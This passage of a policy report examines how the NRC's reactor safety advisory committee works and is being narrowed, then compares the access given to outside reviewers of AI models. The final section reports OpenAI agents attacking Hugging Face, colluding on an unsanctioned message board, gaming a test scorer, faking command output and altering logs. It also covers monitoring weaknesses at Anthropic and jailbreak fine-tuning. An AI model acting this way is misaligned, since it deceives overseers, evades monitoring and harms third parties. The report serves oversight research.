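| Closed meetings with NRC staff | The sections on meetings and subcommittees do not provide for them. | A member or subcommittee may meet the staff in private to collect information, including on matters the staff have not yet decided. |
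| Check of draft letters | The staff or the vendor may look for proprietary or sensitive information. | They may also check facts. |
| Information behind the committee's reports | The committee has a responsibility to make it public, within the limits of the open-government laws. | The bylaws do not repeat this statement, but the committee must document its full meetings as the Act requires. |

The changes to subcommittee meetings and private meetings with staff matter most, because subcommittees do much of the detailed questioning. The NRC explained in its 2017 procedures that the committee, though not legally required to, ran subcommittee meetings under the full committee's rules so that the public could take part. The current bylaws still aim to keep ordinary subcommittee meetings open, but they also allow private meetings instead.

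The full committee would have difficulty closing a meeting merely because the NRC staff had not reached a decision. The Sunshine Act has no general exemption for discussions that come before a decision, and in *Common Cause v. NRC* (1982), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to let the Commission close its budget meetings on that basis. A subcommittee can meet privately with the staff because the Act's requirements do not apply to such a meeting.

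There is a good argument for allowing such meetings. Staff may speak more frankly about the weak points of an unfinished evaluation, and a member who spots a mistake early can save months of work. But the staff might also settle a serious doubt in private, so that the public hears only the agreed answer. The bylaws offer some protection because a designated federal officer must attend and the full committee must still deliberate on its letter, but they do not require minutes of the private meetings. A short public note of the date, subject and attendees would reveal very little about the vendor or the staff's unfinished work.

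### The August 2026 rule

The NRC's direct final rule of August 2026 also replaces all of Part 7 of its regulations, which governs its advisory committees. As with the changes to Section 2.390, it is unconfirmed whether the new text took effect on 26 October. The NRC wanted to match a government-wide rule issued in December 2025 by the General Services Administration, which oversees federal advisory committees. The NRC says the changes concern terminology, charters, the appointment of members and reporting duties.

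Under the new text, the agency must announce an advisory committee meeting at least seven calendar days ahead. Government-wide rules had long required 15 days, and the notice for the June 2019 meeting appeared 37 days ahead. Seven days would leave almost no time for an outside expert who wants to attend a closed session. If the NRC still uses the deadline in its 2017 procedures, the expert must contact the designated federal officer five working days before the meeting. For a Wednesday meeting, both deadlines fall on the previous Wednesday, so the expert would have to see the notice and respond on the day it came out.

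A vendor cannot close a meeting on its own. The designated federal officer must send a written request to the NRC's General Counsel, its chief lawyer, citing a specific exemption. If the General Counsel agrees, the decision must be in writing and give reasons, and anyone may ask for a copy. The meeting notice must also state the reasons. The request and decision must come before the notice, so someone has to identify the protected subjects in advance.

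The committee must keep detailed minutes of closed meetings too, listing the people present and describing each matter discussed and how the committee resolved it. The chairman must certify the minutes within 90 days. A committee that closes any part of a meeting must also publish a summary of its activities at least once a year. Public access to these records is subject to the Freedom of Information Act, so the agency can still remove trade secrets.

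None of this applies to meetings that only prepare for later discussion. Two or more members may gather information or analyse facts without giving public notice or admitting the public, as long as they do not deliberate. Government-wide rules have allowed such preparation for years, and it is consistent with the private staff meetings in the March bylaws. It is hard to tell when preparation becomes deliberation. A member who asks how a code treats boiling is gathering facts, but if two members then agree that the treatment is good enough, they have started to form the committee's advice.

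### The boron problem at NuScale

The committee reviewed the application for NuScale's first design, the US600, in parts. In February 2019 it considered the staff's evaluation of chapters 2 and 17, and in June it discussed several more chapters. Parts of both sessions could be closed to the public. In early 2020 the committee took up the difficult problem of diluted boron in the reactor's cooling water.

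In normal operation, water heats up in the core and rises through a central channel called the riser. It flows over the top, cools as it passes the steam generator, and returns to the core through an outer space called the downcomer.

In some accidents, the water level can drop below the top of the riser, and liquid stops flowing over it. Boiling then leaves the boron in the core, while water with almost no boron collects in the downcomer. This makes the core safer for a while, because boron absorbs neutrons and is now more concentrated there. But it becomes dangerous if the diluted water later flows back into the core quickly.

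A calculation with invented numbers shows why the total amount of boron does not settle the matter. Assume that the core and the downcomer hold equal amounts of water with 1,000 parts per million of boron, and that the reactor needs at least 900 in the core to stay shut down. After a long period of boiling, all the boron has moved to the core, which now has 2,000 parts per million, while the downcomer has none. If the water mixes completely, both return to 1,000 and the reactor stays shut down. But if clear water suddenly replaces 60 per cent of the water in the core, the concentration there becomes

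0.4 × 2,000 = 800 parts per million

which is too low. An analysis that assumed perfect mixing would miss the problem.

The committee described the danger in a public report on its meeting of 5 and 6 March 2020. NRC staff had asked NuScale about boron during long-term cooling earlier in the review, and by then had drafted a safety evaluation without open items.

During the committee's review, NuScale added small holes in the riser so that water containing boron could keep flowing into the downcomer when the water level was low. It also changed the signals that open the emergency cooling valves. The holes address the cause directly because they reduce the difference in boron concentration before anything can push the diluted water into the core.

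The remaining dispute was about what operators might do. NuScale designed the plant to cope with the accidents in its main safety analysis for 72 hours without operator action. But operators who see a low water level may pump in more water before then, which could restart the flow over the riser and carry diluted water into the core.

Such actions belong in the plant's risk assessment, which estimates how likely different accidents are and what would follow. If the model omits the operators' mistake, the calculated risk doesn't include it, however likely it is. The staff still saw no need to update the assessment, and the committee recorded its partial disagreement in its final letter of July 2020. Boron was not among the three parts of the design left open for later review.

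A reader of the committee's public papers could learn how the boron would separate, that NuScale had changed its design, which risk remained, and that the committee and the staff disagreed about the risk assessment. The journal *Science* was able to explain the dispute to a general audience that summer. An engineer testing the design change would also need to know how fast water passes through the holes and how the boron concentration changes over time. NuScale filed its method for analysing long-term cooling in a proprietary report, with a non-proprietary version for the public.

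### What the case is evidence for

The boron case is good evidence that a second reviewer with full access can be useful even after a large, competent team has reviewed the design. The problem spanned several chapters because it involved core physics, the emergency cooling system and operator behaviour. Reviewers who each read only one chapter may find every part acceptable and miss how the parts interact.

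Full access was probably more important for judging the problem than for noticing it. Any nuclear engineer knows that boiling leaves most of the boron behind, and the public version of the application explained the basic flow of water. But to judge whether the diluted water could reach the core fast enough to matter, and whether the new holes were large enough, reviewers needed detailed dimensions and calculations, and the ability to question the people who made them.

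Publishing the committee's advice also helped. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission could approve Fermi 1 without revealing its advisers' doubts. The NRC certified NuScale's design in 2023, more than two years after the committee published a letter stating its remaining concern, so anyone who commented on the proposed certification could use the letter. The committee could not block either approval.

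It is harder to say how much credit the committee deserves for the design change. The staff were still reviewing the application, and either they or NuScale might have found the same weakness before the review ended. NuScale's later US460 design stores additional boron in the containment vessel, where condensing steam can dissolve it and carry it back to the reactor. But that design also runs at higher power, and the company may have had several reasons for the change.

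We also cannot tell from one case how often a second reviewer finds something important, or what second reviewers miss. We know about the boron problem because reviewers found it, but problems that both the staff and the committee overlooked do not appear in any letter.

Statisticians can estimate how many problems two reviewers both missed if the reviewers worked independently. If the staff found 40 serious problems and the committee found 10, of which 8 were the same, the estimated total would be 40 × 10 / 8 = 50. Together they would have found 42, so about 8 would remain unnoticed. But the ACRS starts from the staff's evaluation, so its findings are not independent and the formula would be misleading. To measure the committee's value properly, the NRC would have to let some members review part of an application before seeing the staff's conclusions, then compare the two lists.

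## The independence of reviewers and their conflicts of interest

A member of the ACRS might hesitate to criticise a design because the vendor once paid the member's salary, because the NRC staff supply the evaluation that the committee checks, or because the administration wants reactors approved quickly. The committee has detailed rules against conflicts of interest involving vendors and writes its own letters, but it has little protection against an administration that wants it to do less.

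### Ties to the vendor

Few people can judge a new reactor design without having worked for a vendor, an electricity company or a national laboratory. In its *Request for Qualified Candidates* (Federal Register, 2026), the NRC sought one new committee member with experience in several of the following: reactors cooled by gas, liquid metal or molten salt; nuclear fuels; heat transfer and fluid flow; high-temperature alloys; and international design codes. Few organisations do this work, so the NRC accepts candidates with financial interests in the industry and considers how far those interests would limit their work on the committee.

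The NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* lists Gregory Halnon as chairman and David Petti as vice chairman. Halnon was an executive at FirstEnergy, an electricity company that ran nuclear plants, and Petti led research on coated-particle fuel at Idaho National Laboratory. Someone who has run fuel tests knows where the measurements go wrong, but may also have spent years arguing that the fuel works. The NRC keeps members out of cases where they have a conflict, since banning everyone with industry experience would exclude much of the expertise it needs.

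Federal ethics law sets the minimum standard. Members work about 100 days a year, and the NRC can pay them for at most 130. That is also the limit for a "special government employee", the legal category for temporary and part-time officials. Under 18 U.S.C. 208, the main criminal law on conflicts of interest, a member may not take part in a matter such as a vendor's application if it would directly and predictably affect the finances of the member, a spouse, a minor child, or a current or prospective employer. A member with a large shareholding in NuScale would have to sell it, stay out of NuScale's application or get a waiver. A violation can lead to a year in prison, or five years if it is wilful.

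The law is more lenient about general rules. A member who works for an electricity company could not help with a letter on that company's own application, but can usually help with one on new licensing rules for the whole industry, provided the rules do not affect the company in some special way.

A separate federal rule on the appearance of bias can keep members out of a case that involves a company they worked for or consulted for within the past year. An engineer who left a vendor five years ago and sold all their shares would normally pass both tests, even if they had designed part of the reactor under review.

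### What Article VII adds

Article VII of the 2026 bylaws partly closes that gap. As ACRS states the rule, members cannot take part in a review of work they completed outside the committee. The bar has no time limit, so it covers a valve that an engineer designed before retiring from the vendor. It does not clearly cover a valve that the engineer's former team designed later, or a calculation method that the engineer promoted for years but did not invent.

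Members have to watch for their own conflicts of interest and report them to the committee's staff before the discussion starts. They also file financial disclosures and take ethics training every year. If a case is unclear, an ethics specialist in the NRC's legal office has to confirm whether there is a conflict.

A member with a conflict can still attend the meeting and speak. If a vendor relies on results from fuel tests that a member once ran at a national laboratory, the member may ask factual questions, correct a colleague who misreads a graph, and offer "technical insights", such as explaining that the temperature sensors read 20 degrees too low towards the end of one test. But they should not call the test programme adequate or badly planned, because a reasonable person might hear that as endorsement or criticism.

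The limits are stricter when the committee writes its letter. The member may still supply facts and technical insights, but should not vote, suggest changes to the text, or express opinions that would influence the committee. The final letter should note that the member was recused from the decision because of the conflict.

These limits are hard to apply, because a fact can be as persuasive as an opinion. If the vendor's safety margin is only 15 degrees, the remark about the sensors could decide the matter. Sending the member out of the room would prevent that influence, but the committee would lose the person who knows the tests best. Outsiders can judge whether the member kept to the facts in an open meeting, but not in a closed session on proprietary test results.

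The ACRS chairman can waive the limits in writing for a particular member after consulting the NRC's lawyers, and the NRC chairman can do the same for the ACRS chairman. These waivers relax only the committee's own rules, because federal statutes override its bylaws. To waive the criminal conflict-of-interest law for an advisory committee member, the official responsible for the appointment must certify in writing that the need for the member's services outweighs the potential conflict.

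The bylaws do not require the committee to publish its waivers or to explain a recusal in its letter. A sentence such as "the member tested this fuel for the vendor until 2019" would help readers judge the letter and rarely reveal a trade secret.

Recusals also reduce the number of people who decide. A major decision needs a majority of the current members, and the bylaws leave recused members out of the count. A committee of ten normally needs six votes, but only four if three members are recused. In a committee of six with three recusals, two members could decide. The Atomic Energy Act allows up to 15 members but sets no minimum, so the committee could shrink, which would make each conflict more serious.

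### Distance from the NRC staff

The committee checks the work of the NRC staff, but it depends on the NRC for its members and support. The bylaws divide control as follows.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Appointing members | The Commission appoints them for four-year terms. The committee may recommend candidates. |
| Reappointing members | The committee's executive director starts the process after consulting its leaders. The Commission decides. |
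| Choosing the chairman | The members vote by secret ballot every year. |
| Approving meetings and agendas | The designated federal officer, who is the executive director or a delegate, must approve them. |
| Hiring consultants | The executive director or a delegate approves each appointment. |
| Writing letters | The members decide the text. |
| Changing the bylaws | Two-thirds of the members must agree, after the executive director has checked that the change is acceptable to the agency. |

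The members control their own letters, which protects them well against the staff they criticise. Staff who wrote a weak safety evaluation also have no say in whether a critical member gets another term. In the NuScale case, the committee could therefore publish its partial disagreement with the staff about diluted boron.

The members have less control over what they may examine. Federal law requires a designated federal officer to approve the agenda of any advisory committee, but the bylaws also make this officer and the executive director responsible for keeping the discussion within the law, executive directives and Commission guidance. If a member reviewing a cooling pump starts asking about evacuation plans, the officer could object that the subject is out of scope. The officer could do this to prevent wasted time or to cut off awkward questions.

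### Pressure from the administration

The Commission has also lost some of its independence from the White House. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. The law that created their posts allows a president to remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In February 2025 President Trump signed an order asserting White House control over the agency (Camacho, 2025, *Trump's executive order puts nuclear safety at risk, experts warn*). To follow that order, the NRC later revised the procedures for ACRS subcommittees, according to its *ACRS Procedures for Meetings*.

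On 13 June 2025 Trump fired NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said he was fired without cause. ExchangeMonitor's *Former NRC staff members criticize Trump's firing of Hanson* (2025) reported that nearly 30 former staff members and a former chairman criticized the decision. The journalist Timothy Gardner quoted a letter in which former NRC chairman Stephen Burns and other signatories warned that political influence would make a costly accident more likely.

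The dismissal matters to the ACRS because the Commission appoints the committee's members and can assign it extra work. A commissioner who fears losing their job has less reason to ask for advice that might delay a reactor the president supports. ACRS members know that the same Commission will decide whether to reappoint them. There is no evidence that any member has softened a letter for this reason, but the committee's rules would not reveal it if one had.

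Section 4(b) of Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, requires cuts to the committee's personnel and functions. It also requires the committee to focus its reviews of permits and licences on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy".

The order does not define those words, and the NRC has not always repeated them accurately. The NRC's notice for the committee's *731st Special Meeting* (2025) uses "truly novel and noteworthy", and its web page on the committee uses "unique, novel and noteworthy". The difference could matter. For example, corrosion in a steam generator is an old problem, so it isn't novel, but a bad case would be noteworthy. The committee could examine it under the order's own wording, but not if an issue had to be both novel and noteworthy.

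The committee began applying the order long before the NRC changed its regulations. The March 2026 bylaws focus its work on proposed reactors and proposed safety standards, and it advises on existing plants only when the Commission asks. In July, the committee reviewed the 553-page proposal to rewrite the licensing rules, looking mainly at the parts it considered unique or novel. In its letter, it supported the proposal "at a high level" and added detailed comments.

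The president cannot by order abolish the committee's central task of reviewing applications for power reactors, because section 182b of the Atomic Energy Act has required these reviews since 1957. But the Act does not specify how thorough they must be.

### The rule of 17 November 2026

The NRC's direct final rule (91 FR 73647, docket NRC-2025-0974) would write the narrower role into six parts of its regulations. In February the agency was still planning it under the title "Rescission of Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Functions", as an NRC list of planned rules shows. The published title omits "Rescission of". According to Gayed, the rule makes these changes:

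- The committee would no longer automatically review the renewal of operating licences, early site permits, design certifications or manufacturing licences. The NRC expects 85 applications to renew the licences of existing plants.
- It would stop reviewing the NRC's whole safety research programme every three years.
- It would need the Commission's approval to start a general study of its own.
- Its reports would have to deal with reactor structures, systems and components that are significant for safety. Emergency planning outside the plant, physical security and routine radiation protection would be out of scope.
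- For factory-built reactors, the committee would review the design when the manufacturer applies for a licence. Later applications for particular sites would not reopen the questions settled then.

Comments close on 17 December 2026, and the planned effective date is 1 February 2027. As with the August rule, the NRC published a matching proposal as a fallback. Bureaucracy Times objected that this procedure gives the change less scrutiny than a normal rulemaking would. The old regulations were still in force in early December, so the committee had to keep reviewing licence renewals.

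The limit on self-initiated work could affect independence the most. In November 1965 the committee wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission about the danger that a reactor's pressure vessel might suddenly rupture. The letter was about reactors in general, not one application, and it surprised both the agency and the industry. Under the new rule, the committee would first have to persuade the NRC that such a study was worthwhile. Existing regulations also let the committee recommend new safety rules and give the NRC 90 days to respond. According to Gayed, the NRC is removing that deadline.

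Opponents could challenge the NRC's account of the legal minimum. Section 29 of the Atomic Energy Act requires the committee to advise on the hazards of "proposed or existing" reactors, and a plant that applies for another 20 years of operation is an existing reactor. The NRC says the Act does not require the committee to review licence renewals. Section 182b supports this position because it lists the applications that the committee must review and omits renewals. But that does not explain why the general duty in section 29 should apply to existing plants only when the Commission asks.

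### Reactors that another department has already authorised

The October 2026 rule on reactors demonstrated by the Department of Energy or the Department of War also affects how much new evidence the NRC and the committee will examine. The NRC proposed the rule on 2 April, received 136 comments and finished it on 22 October, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test Data* (2026). The NRC expected the rule to be published in the last week of October, and it was due to take effect 30 days later.

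NRC regulations already required the developer of a new kind of reactor to show that its safety features work, either through analysis, tests and experience or by testing a prototype. The new rule lets the applicant cite an earlier authorisation by either department as part of that proof. The applicant must show which NRC requirements the authorisation satisfies and how any later changes meet them, as the NRC explains in the final rule.

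Suppose the Department of Energy authorises a small demonstration reactor in Idaho that cools itself with outside air after it shuts down. A company then wants to build a version with twice the power in Arizona. The company can cite the Idaho tests to show that the cooling system works in principle, but it still has to show that the system can remove twice as much heat on a much hotter day.

It is sensible for the NRC to reuse the Department of Energy's tests of a reactor design, since repeating them would cost money and might reveal nothing new. But the department also promotes nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, largely because critics thought its enthusiasm for reactors weakened its regulation of them. Executive Order 14300 tells the NRC to concentrate on risks that arise from the new use of a design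 and not to revisit those the department has already addressed, so the NRC has less reason to look for any mistakes the department made.

Members of Congress have also questioned the separation between the two agencies. In August 2025, three members of a House committee wrote to Energy Secretary Chris Wright about his department's pilot programme, which authorises reactors without an NRC licence. They were concerned that department staff had "broken the firewall" with the NRC, according to Nuclear News' *House E&C Democratic members question the DOE* (2025).

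The October and November rules could reinforce each other. The NRC wants the ACRS to concentrate on first-of-a-kind designs, but a design that has run at a government site may no longer look like one. Although the committee must still report on the construction permit, the NRC might tell it that the demonstrated features are not novel. It would be safer to treat a design as novel until an independent reviewer has examined the evidence from the demonstration.

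### Whether the committee should do less

Supporters of a narrower role argue that the committee repeats work. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2023), a think tank that supports advanced reactors, recommended merging duplicate meetings of the subcommittees and the full committee. It also wanted the Commission to direct members towards novel and safety-significant issues, and perhaps to send them difficult technical questions before the main review begins. Sending questions early could make the committee more useful, because a vendor can change a design cheaply at that stage.

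Some supporters also want to change the law. *Support the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act*, from Rep. Harshbarger's office, argues that Congress gave the committee its duties in 1957, when the government had few experts of its own. The NRC now has a large technical staff, and many developers of advanced reactors plan to apply. Halnon also welcomed the November rule in a statement that Newsroom America reproduced from the NRC, but it was not a committee position.

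The estimated savings are modest. Gayed gives 87.5 hours of review and $23,000 in travel for each licence renewal, or about 7,400 hours and $2 million for 85 renewals. Ending the reviews of safety research would save 73,100 hours, worth $16.1 million, or about $220 an hour. At that hourly rate, the committee's work on all 85 renewals would cost about $3.6 million, including travel.

Most of the labour savings therefore come from the research reviews, although Gayed's headline is about a "bottleneck" in renewals. But renewal reviews can still cause delay. Because the committee normally skips August, a renewal that just misses the July meeting could wait until September, which is a long time when Executive Order 14300 allows a year for the whole decision. A short extra meeting online would solve this problem without ending the reviews.

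Whether the renewal reviews are worth $3.6 million depends on what they prevent. Cleaning up the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion. The 85 reviews would pay for themselves if together they had a 1 in 280 chance of preventing one accident of that size, even without counting harm to people. But 87.5 hours is only about two weeks' work for one person, so supporters of the rule can fairly doubt that such a brief check would find a serious fault the staff had missed.

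Critics worry more about losing expertise than losing hours. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticises the nuclear industry, told Government Executive (2025) that the ACRS had added members and expertise to deal with new designs, and that the order would force it to lose members. The Steady State's *A Step Too Far* makes a similar objection and connects it to the NRC's reliance on other departments' risk analyses. Huff, Wilson and Corradini (a former ACRS member) argued in *Scientific American* that public confidence in nuclear power requires an independent NRC.

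The critics' most useful figures show how much the NRC is changing at once. A letter to the agency's chairman dated 18 September, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), lists 27 rulemakings that affect 47 regulations, along with 71 guidance documents. The letter questions whether the NRC has assessed their combined effect on safety and asks what part the ACRS played in developing them. A committee that reviews only the novel parts of each proposal could approve every proposal and miss a problem caused by several small changes together.

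The critics have not shown that the committee's reviews of licence renewals prevented accidents, and the NRC has estimated only the cost of those reviews. The committee has written public letters on renewals for more than 20 years, so researchers could count how often its advice changed a licence or an inspection programme. If it almost never did, the NRC would have a good case for having the committee review only unusual renewals.

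That argument does not apply to studies the committee starts itself. The Commission can control their cost by limiting hours each year while letting members choose the subjects. If each study needs the Commission's approval, the Commission can block questions about its own decisions.

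## What outside reviewers of AI models are allowed to see

A company needs no licence to release an AI model in the United States, so American developers mostly decide what outside reviewers may see. Some reviewers have had a few days to query a finished model, while others have worked for weeks in a developer's offices with its internal data. The terms vary between reviews, including who may remove passages from the published report.

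### Levels of access

A language model writes text one token at a time, and each token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick the next token. The levels of access differ in how much of this calculation a reviewer can see or change.

With black-box access, the reviewer sends the model questions and reads its answers. Some developers also show the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. If the reviewer has the public version and it refuses to help with a cyberattack, the reviewer cannot tell whether the model has the skill to help. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that reviewers can get closer to a model's real limits with a "helpful-only" version,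 which does not refuse requests.

Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probability of each possible next token, or the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes text. Token probabilities help reviewers measure rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. A reviewer who asks 1,000 times has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it, and would need about 30,000 tries for a 95 per cent chance. A reviewer with the token probabilities can calculate how likely that answer is from a single run, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. But this works only for wordings the reviewer has thought of, and a model can word the same advice in thousands of ways.

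White-box access covers everything, including the weights. The reviewer can calculate gradients, which show how a small change to an input or weight would alter the output, and use them to search for inputs that defeat the safeguards. The reviewer can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further. If a model fails a biology test but passes after training on a few examples, it probably had most of the knowledge already.

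A reviewer can do all this without holding a copy of the weights. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) uses the term "de facto white-box" for access that lets a reviewer run any process on the model but not copy its parameters. For example, the reviewer might ask for the activations in one layer, and the developer's computers would compute them and send them back.

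Documents and interviews are a separate kind of access, which can cover the training data, internal test results, the design of the safeguards and how staff use the model. For example, reviewers might find in a developer's records that the training data included the questions in a safety test, which would make the model's score on that test meaningless. Reviewers would find it hard to establish this overlap from the weights alone.

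| Access | A question it can answer | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box, public version | Does the product refuse common dangerous requests? | What could the model do if someone got past the safeguards? |
| Black-box, safeguards off | Can the model carry out a particular cyberattack? | If it fails, did it hold back? |
| Grey-box | How likely is a particular answer? Do the activations change when the model seems to recognise a test? | How would the model behave after further training? |
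| White-box | What could the model do after a thief retrained it? Which internal features cause a behaviour? | Does the developer use the safeguards it describes? |
| Documents and interviews | What did the developer test, and what did it leave out? | Are the developer's own results correct? |

Nobody has a reliable method for reading a model's goals from its weights, so even a reviewer with white-box access who finds nothing alarming has not shown that the model is safe.

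### The argument for deeper access

Stephen Casper and colleagues made the best-known case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They argued that reviewers who can only question a model will miss failures, because they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Such reviewers will also learn little about why a failure happened. Attacks that use gradients can find failures that questioning misses. They also wanted reviewers to see code, documentation and internal test results, which they called "outside-the-box" access. To prevent leaks, they proposed contracts, secure rooms on the developer's premises, and interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's computers.

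The main objection is that even partial access can reveal secrets. At its last step, a model multiplies an internal list of *h* numbers by a fixed table to produce scores for *v* tokens, and *v* is normally much larger than *h*. Every list of scores it can produce therefore lies in a space of only *h* dimensions. Someone who collects or reconstructs more than *h* such lists can calculate *h*, a design detail that developers often keep secret. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this method on commercial OpenAI models in 2024. Reviewers who work for several developers could also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

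Charnock and colleagues think safeguards from other industries can probably control these risks. They also point out that supervising reviewers takes up developers' staff time. Their own proposal combines model access with information and time in three levels:

- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, which might suit a minor update.
- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for models with significantly greater capabilities.
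- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for a step change in capabilities or when the decision to release a model depends on the review.

The time outside reviewers were allowed for testing a model ranged from none before release to more than 20 working days. The testing organisation Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. So little time can cancel the benefit of deep access, because reviewers have to build their tests, find the faults in them and run them again.

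Reviews that are deep in one respect and shallow in another are hard to place on a single scale. A reviewer who reads a long confidential report but never uses the model has more information but less model access than AL1 provides. Several of the most important reviews of 2026 were like this.

There appears to be no public case of a leading developer letting outsiders copy, inspect or directly edit the weights of a closed frontier model. The closest thing is fine-tuning through an interface, which lets outsiders change how a model behaves without seeing its weights. In 2023 Qiusi Zhan and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4 on as few as 340 examples, after which it complied with about 95 per cent of their harmful requests.

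Much of the evidence for white-box testing therefore comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Outsiders have had little chance to check whether the methods also work on closed models, though it is reasonable to expect that they do.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of the reports in which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, assesses the risks of its own models. In August 2026 Anthropic published a redacted version of the latest, *Risk Report* (2026). One part deals with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a resulting catastrophe was low, and divided its argument into eight claims. Some concern the models' abilities, such as the claim that they are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". Others concern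 training, or the chance that monitoring and other barriers would stop a model that tried to cause harm.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version. They called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions.

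METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but for a different reason. METR gave most weight to the limits of the models' abilities, not to the safeguards or the training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The rating stayed the same, but the reason for it matters when the next model is released. If the risk is low because monitoring works, it may stay low as models improve, whereas an argument based on models' limited capabilities no longer holds once they become more capable.

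Reviewers who see only the developer's report can find gaps in the reasoning, but they have to take most of the data on trust. METR's May review (2026) shows why other evidence helps. Anthropic had argued in its February report, partly from a survey about how people used the model, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development. METR criticised the survey's small sample and wording, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because its own tests indicated that the model could not do such research in key fields, and because no one had publicly reported that it had.

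Reviewers can also check whether redactions mislead the public if they see both the redacted and unredacted versions. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without the redactions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR also used other internal materials, written answers and interviews with staff.

### The investigation of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI let two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reproduces METR's opening statement, names the investigators as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and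 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who worked for METR under contract. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's premises but spent six, as OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data.

For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including their raw chain of thought, and arranged conversations with staff. Almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI did not pay for the investigation but supplied the computing for the analysis. The agreement covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack. It excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in went, and whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

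OpenAI could redact non-public information from METR's report, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. METR stated that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report noted it. The published report described the agents' projects in detail and quoted from their reasoning. OpenAI wrote a separate account, which the investigators did not see before publication and did not try to confirm.

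About 1,200 agents in supposedly separate environments had shared an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within four hours they had a general method for cheating on ExploitGym. Their private reasoning suggested that they most often wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to get the answers to their tasks. They feared the scorer would fail them if it noticed how they had obtained the answers. The investigators could not have established this from the network traffic or the stolen files, so access to the raw reasoning changed the explanation of the attack.

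The transcripts were not fully reliable either. More than 96 of them, over 7 per cent, showed false output because agents had learned to display one command while running another. The fakes that Greenblatt describes were simple tests and easy to notice. The agents also altered some logs, but the investigators found no case where they had succeeded in changing the records OpenAI used to produce the transcripts. Reviewers would need to compare the transcripts with independent records to catch a more skilful forgery.

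The investigators also could not query the internal model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. Transcripts record what the agents did, but not what they would have done under other conditions. For instance, to find out whether the agents would have left Hugging Face alone if OpenAI had told them exactly how the scorer worked, someone would have to run the model again with that one change.

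The team had so little time that it relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models to read the transcripts. One of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity under investigation. A human reviewer with such a close connection to the subject would normally have to declare it. In one case, an AI analyst failed to make clear that an agent's misleading request to change some code was malicious.

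The investigation explains one week of misconduct well, but its limited scope means it cannot establish how common such behaviour was. OpenAI had disclosed that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. OpenAI also decides whether to invite the same reviewers again, which gives them a reason to accept narrow terms even if they take no money.

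### Employee-like access

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced broader terms, saying in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give METR staff "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six of them received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can no longer veto their conclusions but can still require them to redact certain sensitive information, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

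Anthropic said it could not publish all safety-relevant information because some would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead study the information and publish reasoned conclusions. The company also said evaluators should not hold shares in the developer they assess.

The first results came on 5 November, after METR staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025,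 though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

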